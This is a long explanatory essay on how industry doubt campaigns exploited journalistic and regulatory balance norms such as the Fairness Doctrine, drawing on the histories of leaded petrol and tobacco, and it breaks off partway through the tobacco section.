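# How manufactured doubt campaigns exploit norms of fairness and balance

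## Manufactured doubt and the norm of hearing both sides

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an interested party to make a well-supported finding look more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The party is often an industry that expects regulation or lawsuits if the public accepts the finding. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) gives the example of the sugar industry, which deflected blame for rising rates of chronic disease from sugar to dietary fat. Campaigns differ in their methods, but many have made the same modest-sounding request to appear alongside the scientists as the other side of the question.

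The request relies on a balance norm, a rule or habit of presenting opposing positions on a disputed question. A reporter follows one when he quotes a minister on a new tax and then calls the opposition for a reply. Broadcasting regulators, teachers and, more recently, companies that build AI assistants also have balance norms. Journalists value balance but don't agree on what it is. According to *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* (2022), it can mean seeking out every side of a story or just keeping a detached, neutral tone.

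False balance means presenting positions as comparably supported when the evidence for them is very unequal. In September 2025 the US president warned against taking paracetamol in pregnancy, and the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (2026) criticises news coverage that treated the warnings and the scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. *A dangerous balancing act* (2019) points out that false balance usually comes from a sincere attempt to avoid bias. It can arise without any campaign, but a campaign steadily supplies opposing positions for journalists to include.

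Goldberg and Vandenberg compared the well-documented cases of tobacco, coal, sugar, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and a circle of scientists around the Marshall Institute, an American think tank that played down global warming. They listed 28 tactics. One of these, appealing to the mass media, includes appeals to journalistic balance, and they found this tactic in three of the five cases. They define manufactured doubt as requiring someone to alter or misrepresent facts, but their list also includes tactics that don't require this. A company can dwell on flaws in a study's design that barely affect the result, which is the first tactic on the list, or ask for equal treatment, without saying anything false.

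### The Fairness Doctrine and what it protected

American broadcasting law explicitly required balance from 1949 to 1987. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, set out the requirement in a report on editorialising, and it became known as the Fairness Doctrine. Every station had to give a reasonable share of its airtime to controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views on those issues a reasonable opportunity to reach the audience.

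The duty to air opposing views was demanding. In *Fairness Doctrine*, a history written for the US Congress, Ruane (2011) explains that a station could not simply wait for someone to ask for a reply. It had to work out which opposing views mattered and who could best present them, and it had to bear the cost if no sponsor would. The FCC asked whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, without reviewing the merits of the competing views. The FCC's wording limited the duty to views held by "responsible elements", but once an issue counted as controversial, it did not compare the evidence on each side.

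People often confuse the Fairness Doctrine with the equal-time rule, as Pickard (2018) notes in *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine*. Congress enacted the equal-time rule in 1927. It covers only candidates for public office and requires a station that gives or sells time to one candidate to offer the same to the rivals. The FCC created the Fairness Doctrine, which could apply to any controversial public issue, from pay television to nuclear plant construction. It required stations to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, but not equal time. The FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987 and deleted the leftover text from its rules in 2011, while the equal-time rule remained in force.

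The case for the fairness doctrine rested partly on the power of broadcasters, because radio frequencies were scarce and a government licence gave its owner control of a channel that most citizens could never have. This argument reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), after a preacher attacked the author Fred Cook on a Pennsylvania station and the station refused Cook free time to reply. The Court sided with Cook and put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. It reasoned that station owners could otherwise sell time to the highest bidder and broadcast only people they agreed with. Its second reason was that free speech law exists to preserve a marketplace of ideas "in which truth will ultimately prevail", and a channel that carries only one view has no built-in way to correct its errors.

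Appeals to fairness carry weight because many people with little other access to an audience have relied on balance norms. In 1948 a civil rights group wrote to the FCC that stations gave in to pressure from business and veterans' organisations and refused airtime to unions, black Americans and other minorities who wanted to answer attacks. Conservatives later made much the same complaint. Pickard quotes Phyllis Schlafly, who led the campaign against a constitutional amendment on equal rights for women, telling the FCC that without the fairness doctrine her side could not have had even its "measly five percent" of news coverage.

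Even without a doubt campaign, the doctrine gave stations a reason to avoid controversy, because most enforcement actions concerned missing viewpoints and few concerned stations that ignored public issues altogether. The Supreme Court had dismissed this danger as speculative in 1969. After an inquiry that drew more than a hundred formal submissions, the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that the rule did reduce coverage of controversial issues. Mark Fowler, the FCC's chairman at the time, was eager to be rid of the rule, which is a reason to read the finding with some care. In *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, Magarian (2008) finds merit on both sides of the wider dispute between supporters, who saw the doctrine as a check on media owners and advertisers, and opponents, who saw it as a tool for governing elites and powerful interest groups.

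### Why two sides look like a dispute

Most readers cannot examine the evidence on most questions, but they can draw inferences from how an outlet covers a question. If editors usually reserve two-sided reports for live disputes, then a two-sided report is evidence of a live dispute.

Some invented figures show how strong that evidence can be. Suppose that half of all questions are in dispute, and that an outlet gives two sides to 90% of the disputed questions and 10% of the settled ones. Out of 1,000 questions, 450 disputed ones get two sides, and so do 50 settled ones. A reader who meets a two-sided report rightly infers a 90% chance that the dispute is real:

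P(dispute | two sides) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose a campaign raises the share of settled questions that get two sides from 10% to 60%. The outlet then runs 450 two-sided reports on disputed questions and 300 on settled ones, and the right inference falls to 450 out of 750:

P(dispute | two sides) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

A reader who does not know about the campaign still infers 90%. The campaign achieved this without winning any argument or offering any evidence about the questions themselves.

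A reader who does know about it is also worse off. That reader correctly lowers their confidence to 60%, but has to apply the same discount to the 450 reports on real disputes, because the format no longer separates them from the rest. Honest dissenters therefore lose some credibility too.

Real campaigns usually target a single question, which is worse for the reader. If the outlet gives two-sided treatment to one more settled question out of the 1,000, it runs 501 two-sided reports, of which 450, or 89.8%, cover real disputes. The reader's usual trust in the format is still almost exactly right on average, so the reader has no way to tell from experience that it is wrong on the very question the campaign targeted.

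### The threshold judgment

A balance norm applies only to disputed questions, so someone has to make a threshold judgment about whether a question is disputed enough for the norm to apply. An editor makes this judgment when deciding whether to seek an opposing quote. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the station made it first, and the FCC and the courts could review it.

In August 1971, two federal appeals courts ruling four days apart found one issue controversial and let broadcasters treat another as settled. In *Friends of the Earth v. Federal Communications Comm'n* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that television adverts for big cars and leaded petrol presented one side of a controversial issue, a victory for environmental campaigners with no commercial interest. In *Larus & Brother Co. v. FCC* (1971), the Fourth Circuit held that a station could reasonably treat the harm of smoking as beyond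 controversy, so cigarette makers had no automatic right to answer anti-smoking announcements. The companies objected, with some merit, that the FCC had given no objective standard for deciding when a controversy ends. The court found that government health reports and new legislation justified the decision in this case, and said the doctrine "requires a current judgment", but it gave no general standard either.

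Whether a subject counts as controversial can also depend on how broadly it is described. In a 1970s dispute over the NBC documentary "Pensions", the network said its subject was some problems of some pension plans, on which there was no controversy. The FCC said the programme had attacked the private pension system as a whole and argued for regulating it, which was controversial. The court sided with NBC. Bazelon, dissenting in *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, accused the majority of dividing the issue into parts and then finding each part uncontroversial.

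A doubt campaign only has to persuade an editor that people are still arguing, not that its position is right or even likely. By arguing loudly enough, it can help make that true. Part of the problem is that "controversial" can describe disagreement among experts or among the public. Harker's *Creating Scientific Controversies* describes cases in which experts broadly agree while the public perceives deep scientific doubt. An editor who judges by public disagreement will treat all of these cases as controversial.

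Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, thinks that research on manufactured doubt has focused too much on doubt and too little on controversy. Such research shows how a campaign picks apart data and statistics, but it tends to miss how the campaign appeals to fairness, open-mindedness and free inquiry to create the appearance of a continuing debate among scientists. Ceccarelli found that some campaigns use controversy to delay a policy, such as limits on carbon emissions, while others use it to obtain a new one, such as a rule that schools must teach alternatives to evolution.

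In either case, scientists who refuse to debate look dogmatic and hostile to free speech, while those who agree lead the audience to infer that experts are divided, whatever anyone says on stage. Ceccarelli adds that scientists often respond with arrogant dismissal, which confirms the campaign's portrayal of them.

Instead of omitting a minority position or giving it equal billing, editors can use weight-of-evidence reporting, which mentions the position and says where most evidence or expert opinion lies. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020) stresses that journalists only have to find out where the evidence and expert thought lie, not determine the truth themselves. This gives readers the fact missing from the arithmetic above, so they no longer have to guess it from the format. The editor still has to get that fact right, and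 a campaign can try to influence that as well.

### Evidence of manufacture

A party that overstates uncertainty may be sincere. Dissent is valuable in science, and Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consent*, a lawyer's blog post, argues that accusations of "manufacturing doubt" serve to silence it. Showing that doubt was manufactured therefore requires evidence of what the party knew and intended, as well as evidence that its position was weak.

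Private planning documents are the most direct evidence of a campaign's purpose, because they record it in the planners' own words. The best-known is a 1969 tobacco memo containing the phrase "doubt is our product". Some of these documents leak, and others emerge through legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Goldberg and Vandenberg say discovery was essential to all five of their case studies. A court finding adds a further check, since the accused party has had the chance to explain its documents and call its own witnesses, but it covers only the defendants, statements and years that were before the court.

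Undisclosed funding proves less by itself. A paid scientist can be right, and Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that industry money does not necessarily mean bias. Concealment matters because the audience counts a sponsored speaker as independent and so overestimates how many people hold the view. In three of their cases, Goldberg and Vandenberg found parties hiding their involvement through methods such as ghostwritten articles, shell companies and lawyers' confidentiality.

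Inconsistency is even weaker evidence. Ceccarelli's example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa refused to distribute HIV drugs because of supposed uncertainty about the cause of AIDS. Before taking office, he had argued that patients should get even unproven drugs because waiting for certainty was unethical. The reversal suggests that the uncertainty was a convenient excuse for saving money, but he may have changed his mind.

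Goldberg and Vandenberg advise weighing such signs together, because health advocates with strong evidence also sometimes exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences. They concede that it is not always possible to establish intent. The historical record also depends on legal discovery, which skews it towards industries that have been sued. If nobody has sued a company, the absence of incriminating papers is little evidence of how it behaved.

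## Leaded petrol and the demand for proof, 1921 to 1996

On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the badly timed burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. The additive cost about a penny a gallon. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, but within a few years nearly all American petrol contained the additive, and the United States did not ban it from road fuel completely until 1996. For most of that time, its makers paid for most of the research and asked their critics for proof, so they had little need to ask for a hearing as one of two sides.

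Scientists warned the US government about leaded petrol before it went on sale in February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes a chemist who wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that leaded petrol was "a serious menace to the public health" and that lead dust would settle on busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked the makers about the danger, Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery, replied that they had thought hard about the question but had no experimental data.

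General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The first contract kept the bureau from issuing progress reports to the press. By August 1924 the bureau had also agreed to submit its papers to the Ethyl Corporation for approval, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive.

That October, five workers died within days at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, and 35 of their 44 surviving colleagues suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers had also died at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) gives a total of 13 to 15 deaths, while the figures in Kovarik's *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (2005) add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel. The day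 after the fifth New Jersey death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not collect.

### The 1925 conference

In May 1925, Ethyl suspended sales and the Surgeon General brought more than a hundred people from industry, labour and public health to Washington for a one-day conference. The companies argued that the additive saved fuel at a time when many experts expected oil to run out, and Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God". They blamed the deaths on careless handling of the concentrated chemical in factories, and said the diluted product had been sold for 27 months without a known case of poisoning among the public.

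Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate its factory poisonings, promised that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual hazard to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion".

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted the makers to prove the additive harmless before they sold it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Hamilton pointed out that a company might control conditions in a factory but could not control them across a whole country.

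Most of the public health experts disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton. According to Rosner and Markowitz, many thought it unfair to ban a valuable product without definite proof of harm, and the president of the American Public Health Association saw nothing in city health statistics to justify a ban. This was a defensible view in 1925, when nobody had good data on exhaust lead. Some experts were less sure in private. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* supporting the fuel's "complete safety" while working as a consultant to Ethyl. He told a government colleague that he could agree with a doctor who wanted lead kept out of public use, but that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. He did not tell the editorial's readers about his consulting work or his reservations.

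The best evidence that the companies misled the public concerns alternatives to lead. In April 1925, Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that could prevent knock. Yet in 1922, Kovarik found, Midgley had written that alcohol and benzene were already known to reduce it. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, conceded at the conference that other fuels could prevent knock, but said the industry could not achieve this with its great volume of ordinary petrol. Four months later, Howard wrote privately to Kettering that Standard Oil's benzene blend prevented knock as well as leaded petrol did, or better.

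The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of independent experts. The committee studied 252 men in Ohio, including 134 drivers and garage workers who used or handled leaded petrol, others who worked with unleaded petrol, and a group from factories with heavy lead dust. It found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of poisoning. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, it relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine.

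A study of 134 exposed men could easily miss a serious problem. Suppose leaded petrol had poisoned one in every thousand people who worked around it. The study would still have found no cases about 87% of the time (0.999^134 ≈ 0.87), although a city with a million people similarly exposed would have had a thousand cases. A few months of study also could not show the effects of decades of exposure.

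In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) notes that the press widely reported the finding as showing that leaded petrol was safe. Sales resumed that year. The Public Health Service did not fund the further studies, and Kehoe carried them out for Ethyl instead.

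### Kehoe's position

Kehoe became director of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and medical director of Ethyl at the same time. Over the next forty years he developed a scientific case for leaded petrol.

- Lead in the body is natural. Kehoe found it in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in villagers in rural Mexico.
- The body copes with it. He fed measured doses to volunteers, or had them breathe it, and concluded that they came to excrete as much lead as they took in.
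- Below a threshold it does no harm. He put this at about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.
- The public is far below the threshold, so its exposure is no cause for concern.

Each claim made the critics' case harder to prove. If lead was natural, finding it in a child's blood was not evidence of pollution. If harm began only at 80 micrograms, a doctor who measured 40 had found nothing wrong. Kehoe also defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so a child who merely learned more slowly would not count as a case.

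Anyone who still wanted to prove harm needed data. According to *The removal of lead from gasoline* (Needleman, 2000), most of the data on lead's toxicity from 1926 to 1965 came from Kehoe's laboratory, and the consensus in that period was that atmospheric lead was harmless. The lead industry built the laboratory, financed most of Kehoe's research, and paid all of his salary except for a dollar a year from the university. Tobacco companies would later finance science in a similar way, through a research committee of their own. Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that makers and sellers of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in the general population.

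Nriagu calls this arrangement the "show me the data" paradigm and argues that Ethyl could not lose under it. If leaded petrol was safe, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was dangerous, proving so would take decades, during which sales would continue and the public would bear the harm. Kehoe's promise to stop selling had no legal force, and Ethyl could always find some uncertainty in a study it disliked. Nriagu also says the industry's research spending was designed primarily to generate uncertainty, but the documents he quotes show only that the industry dominated the research and that Kehoe was proud of its influence. Kehoe may well have believed everything he said, but with so little independent research, his mistakes could go uncorrected for decades.

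### Patterson separates natural lead from typical lead

Research on the age of the Earth exposed the mistake in Kehoe's first claim. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was dating meteorites from the lead that forms as uranium decays. Stray lead in the air, the water, his chemicals and even his own hair kept distorting his results. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified materials, and realised that scientists without such precautions had been measuring contamination along with their samples.

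Kehoe's comparison groups had also been exposed to lead. His "unexposed" workers came from a plant that made tetraethyl lead, and the Mexican villagers cooked in and ate from pottery containing lead. He showed that lead was common in people and took this to mean that it was natural.

In a 1965 article, Patterson insisted on distinguishing "typical" levels of lead from "natural" ones, the levels before human pollution. He used geochemical evidence to estimate that air had once contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, at least 2,000 times as much. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Later measurements in Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that lead pollution had risen steeply since the industrial revolution.

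Patterson's measurements removed the main reason for assuming that ordinary exposure was safe, but they did not prove that petrol had made anyone ill. He inferred that harm was likely because he expected a poison's effects to increase gradually as exposure rose, with no sudden step from safety to sickness.

Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the subject, but recommended that the journal print it so that its faults would be on display. Patterson later wrote to Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in the hope of favourable results, and that after he turned them down he lost long-standing contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. His letter is evidence of the visit, but the order of events doesn't prove that Ethyl caused the cancellations.

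Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart in June 1966, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was not the slightest evidence that people were absorbing more lead from the air than in 1937, and that lead levels in Cincinnati's air had fallen. Muskie asked whether other doctors shared Kehoe's certainty that lead was harmless at levels too low to cause outright poisoning. Kehoe doubted that many did, but said he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson answered with figures from a national air-sampling network that showed lead in Cincinnati's air rising. He replied "Not if your purpose is to sell lead" when Muskie asked whether it was logical to classify lead levels as natural, typical or contaminated.

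Patterson was able to present his case at the hearing, but the National Academy of Sciences left him off the panel on airborne lead it set up in 1970. Needleman reports that the Academy also passed over three other researchers who had raised concerns about lead, though it made one of them a consultant. Kehoe, three DuPont scientists and one from Ethyl were also consultants, and industry scientists drafted important sections of the report. An Academy official defended the choice of members by saying that they served as individuals, whoever employed them. Another staff member undercut that defence by telling a reporter that two of the excluded scientists might have disrupted the work. The panel found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised blood lead, and the industry again announced that its product had been cleared. Needleman is not a neutral source,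 since his own research later came under attack, but he quotes both the Academy and its critics.

### The court's answer to the demand for proof

Congress changed the debate in 1970 by allowing the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Three years later the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl and other companies sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm and show that petrol lead caused it on its own, apart from the lead people got from food and old paint.

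Scientists could not easily have met that second demand, because lead from every source mixes in the blood. Two of the three judges who first heard the case still ruled for the companies in 1974. The full D.C. Circuit reversed them five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

The majority reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if it turns aside, so a law against endangering health lets an agency act before anyone is hurt. It noted that Congress had written "adverse effect" elsewhere in the same act when it meant to require actual harm, and had dropped a draft that would have required specific scientific findings. It also let the agency consider lead from petrol as adding to the lead people already absorbed from other sources.

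As a fallback, Ethyl argued that harm must at least be probable. The court rejected a fixed probability threshold because danger depends on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity. For example, a 10% chance of 10,000 poisonings is as bad on average as 1,000 certain ones, but only the second would meet a requirement that harm be probable.

Jerome Cole of the Lead Industries Association, the producers' trade body, made a fair point in 1975 when he wrote that nobody can ever prove a substance absolutely safe. He argued that ignorance of its effects was a reason for more research but not for strict limits. The D.C. Circuit did not require proof of safety. It accepted the agency's finding of a "significant risk", based on evidence that the judges could review, and noted that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction and not an immediate ban. The court never held that science had proved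 petrol lead harmful, and it observed that certainty about such questions might come only after the fact.

### Needleman's study and the fall in blood lead

Stronger evidence came in 1979, three years after the ruling. Blood mainly reflects recent lead exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who studied lead in children, and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 primary school children in Massachusetts. They then tested 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low tooth lead, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on average on an IQ test, after the researchers adjusted for differences in family background. Teachers also rated the wider group of children who had given teeth, and they reported more problems such as distractibility as tooth lead rose.

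A study like this cannot rule out every other difference between the children, as the industry pointed out. Cole told the *New York Times* that there was "no persuasive evidence" that low-level lead affected intelligence (quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*). Researchers in other countries tested the finding by repeating the work and got similar results.

Needleman's opponents also attacked his honesty. In 1982, according to Kovarik, a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating data, and an EPA advisory body eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991 he faced a misconduct inquiry through the National Institutes of Health, which Kovarik traces to a suggestion from a law firm representing Ethyl. Kovarik, whose account is openly sympathetic to Needleman, writes that this inquiry also upheld his methods and conclusions. The accusers may have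 been sincere despite their industry ties, but because of their charges Needleman spent years defending work that others had already reproduced.

Meanwhile, the removal of lead from petrol provided a nationwide test of Kehoe's position. Lead was being removed partly for health reasons and partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution limits. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by about half, and a national health survey found that average blood lead fell by about 37%.

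Kehoe had taught that people got far more lead from food and drink than from air, which implied that removing lead from petrol should make little difference. US regulators cut the limit to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon in 1986, and on 1 January 1996 the law banned the little leaded fuel still on sale for road vehicles. Kovarik gives an average blood lead level for American children under six of 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s and 3.6 by 1996. Other sources of lead were declining too, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the fall was due to petrol, but blood lead also dropped in other countries as they phased out leaded fuel.

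### When the industry became one of two sides

Howard told the 1925 conference that it had heard "facts on both sides", but immediately added that most of them favoured his product. He wanted the government to settle the matter in Ethyl's favour, and continued debate would have hurt sales. For the next forty years most experts accepted the industry's view, so equal treatment of both sides would have helped only its critics. The term "manufactured doubt" also doesn't quite fit those years, because there was no well-supported finding of harm from lead in petrol to cast doubt on. The industry's control of the research had helped to prevent one.

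After 1965 the industry's approach moved closer to the equal-time pattern. In April 1968 the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* published a special issue on lead that included an article by Patterson. The Lead Industries Association (1968) responded with a letter to the editor and a plan to send its own pamphlet, at its own expense, to a mailing list of about 5,000 names, apparently the magazine's. By 1975, Cole was writing that dozens of public hearings and a "virtual army" of scientists had left the issues much as they were in the beginning. He presented the length of the controversy as a sign that critics had no case. He still said that lead in petrol was safe, rather than just calling the question open.

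Balance norms did more for the critics of leaded petrol than for the industry. Muskie heard Patterson as well as Kehoe, the best-known expert in the field, and in 1971 environmental campaigners used the Fairness Doctrine to seek a reply to advertisements for leaded petrol. Weight-of-evidence reporting would have served the public badly in 1960, because a reporter who asked what most experts thought would have been sent to Kehoe.

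## Tobacco and the right of reply on air, 1953 to 2006

In mid-December 1953, the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer had worried their customers, and according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives feared for the survival of their industry. They were in a weaker position than the makers of leaded petrol, who had been able to ask their critics for data that nobody had collected. Researchers in the United States and Britain had already reported in 1950 that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily.

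The companies hired Hill and Knowlton, a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that it would be better to support science than to shun it, and to amplify the scientists who doubted the link with disease. In a memo that month, the firm wrote that the only problem was "confidence, and how to establish it", during what might be a long period of scientific doubt.

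### The Frank Statement and the research committee

On 4 January 1954, the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, and it reached an estimated 43 million people. They began by conceding that reputable doctors had carried out the recent experiments on mice. They then wrote that other eminent scientists questioned the results, that authorities did not agree on what caused lung cancer, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. They addressed the studies of human patients only briefly, saying that such statistics could equally well incriminate many other aspects of modern life.

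They also said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and pledged to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". George Weissman, a Philip Morris vice president, went further in a speech that year, saying the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any knowledge that it was harming its customers. Kehoe had made almost the same offer for leaded petrol in 1925.

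To fulfil the research pledge, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of outside scientists chose which projects to fund, but Hill and Knowlton ran the committee on the companies' behalf, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* records. The committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist highly respected in cancer research, so the committee could offer reporters a well-known scientist to quote whenever a new study appeared.

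Hill and Knowlton also collected published statements by doctors and scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer. In April 1954 the committee printed about three dozen of them in a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which it sent to doctors and the press. Many of the people quoted had no connection with the industry. But a list of sceptics doesn't show what share of specialists agree with them. If a country has 10,000 specialists and 98% of them accept a finding, a newspaper could quote a different one of the other 200 every week for nearly four years.

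### Editors and Edward R. Murrow

Hill and Knowlton's staff and the committee's officers visited publishers and editors, offered them material and asked them to treat the subject fairly. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write that the industry manufactured a debate by convincing the media that responsible journalists had a duty to present both sides (quoted in LitCharts, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*).

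In the mid-1950s, a conscientious editor might have included the tobacco industry's view without any prompting. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?* describes a 1954 magazine report in which Charles Cameron of the American Cancer Society praised the methods of a new study but was not convinced that heavy smoking made people more susceptible to cancer in general. Little, the industry's scientist, agreed with him and called for much more basic research. A reader would have seen the cancer charity's official and the industry's scientist on the same side.

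The best-known case involves Edward R. Murrow, whose CBS documentary series *See It Now* had challenged Senator Joseph McCarthy. According to Indiana University Libraries' *See It Now*, Murrow and his producer, Fred Friendly, had unusual freedom from the network's managers, so the industry could not expect CBS to restrain them. Representatives of the committee and of Hill and Knowlton met Murrow, Friendly and their staff, who were planning two programmes on cigarettes and lung cancer. According to Hill and Knowlton's report of the meeting, the staff wanted a "coldly objective" treatment and would make a special effort to show that the facts were not yet established.

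CBS broadcast the programmes on 31 May and 7 June 1955. Little told Murrow on air that nobody had identified a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote internally that smoke from the company's Camel cigarettes contained several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes known carcinogens, and that the company needed a way to remove them.

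It is hard to tell how much the meeting changed the programmes. The account comes from a public relations firm reporting on its own success, and many independent scientists in 1955 would also have told Murrow that the facts were unsettled. The industry's request worked partly because it matched what a careful journalist already wanted to do.

### The reasoning of the 1969 memo

By 1969 the industry's position had become much harder to defend. A committee of scientists advising the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and most of the public had come to believe that cigarettes were harmful in some way. In 1969 someone at Brown and Williamson, the maker of Kool and Viceroy, wrote a proposal, now known as the "doubt is our product" memo, for a public campaign on smoking and health.

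The author described the task as if it were an ordinary marketing problem. The consumer was the mass public, the product was doubt, and the competitor was the body of anti-cigarette fact already in people's minds. The author considered doubt the best means of competing with those facts and also the way to establish a controversy. People in the business knew of a controversy, the author wrote, but the public did not. If the company established one "at the public level", it could put across what the author called the real facts.

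The author also recognised that the company could not claim that cigarettes were good for people, because it had no information to support this. It therefore could not hope to win the argument, but it did not need to, because a smoker who thinks experts are still divided has a reason to put off quitting, even if nobody has persuaded him that cigarettes are safe.

Despite the memo's famous phrase, its author wanted the campaign to tell the truth. The memo describes truth as the company's message and argues that well-documented facts would let the company dominate a controversy. The author may have been sincere, since the memo calls the belief that cigarettes cause disease a false conviction. The memo is good evidence of how one company's marketers thought, but as a proposal it does not prove that every cigarette company had adopted the same plan or that the 1953 executives had thought in these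 terms.

### Airtime to answer cigarette advertisements

The Fairness Doctrine made presenting two sides a legal requirement on radio and television. In the dispute over smoking, an opponent of smoking used it first. On 24 November 1966, WCBS-TV in New York showed three cigarette advertisements. John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, said they presented smoking as manly and "a necessary part of a rich, full life". He asked the station to give responsible groups free time to reply, roughly as much as the advertising received, which he put at five to ten minutes a day. The station answered that its programmes had already covered smoking and health, and that the doctrine might not apply to advertisements.

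The FCC ruled for Banzhaf in June 1967 and confirmed the decision that September in *In the Matter of Television Station WCBS-TV, New York, N.Y.* A station that carried cigarette advertisements had to give a significant amount of time to the opposing view that smoking, however enjoyable, might be a health hazard. Each station could decide how to do this and how much time was enough. The FCC refused to require one minute of reply for each minute of advertising, because this would probably have driven cigarette advertisements off the air, and Congress had chosen in 1965 to require a warning on packets and leave advertisements alone for the time being.

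All three national networks, the broadcasters' trade association and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for the cigarette makers, asked the FCC to reconsider. They argued that an advertisement for a lawful product expressed no view for anyone to oppose if it said nothing about health. The FCC replied that the advertisements presented one side of the question of whether smoking was desirable. The opponents also warned that the ruling could not logically be limited to cigarettes, and in 1971 the D.C. Circuit did apply the same reasoning to advertisements for big cars and leaded petrol.

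To make stations broadcast the warning, the FCC had to treat the danger of smoking as one side of a controversial issue, although the scientific disagreement was already very lopsided. In 1965 the Senate Commerce Committee heard from 39 doctors and scientists who did not accept that anyone had shown that smoking caused lung cancer or other diseases. The committee also reported that no prominent medical or scientific body had systematically reviewed the evidence and disagreed with the Surgeon General's committee. Including both points made its account a good early example of weight-of-evidence reporting. The equivalent House committee declined to conclude either way.

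In November 1968 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's ruling in *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission*. Broadcasters had argued that the 1965 labelling law left the FCC no power to act and that the ruling violated their freedom of speech. The court rejected both arguments and found that existing broadcasts had not adequately informed the public of the harm, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Banzhaf, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission, et al.*

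### When the advertisements stopped

The same doctrine could also help the industry. On 2 November 1967, less than two months after confirming the Banzhaf ruling, the FCC answered an inquiry from Larry Jonas of the radio station KBMC-FM. It told him that a station that refused cigarette advertisements but broadcast anti-smoking announcements would have to carry pro-smoking messages.

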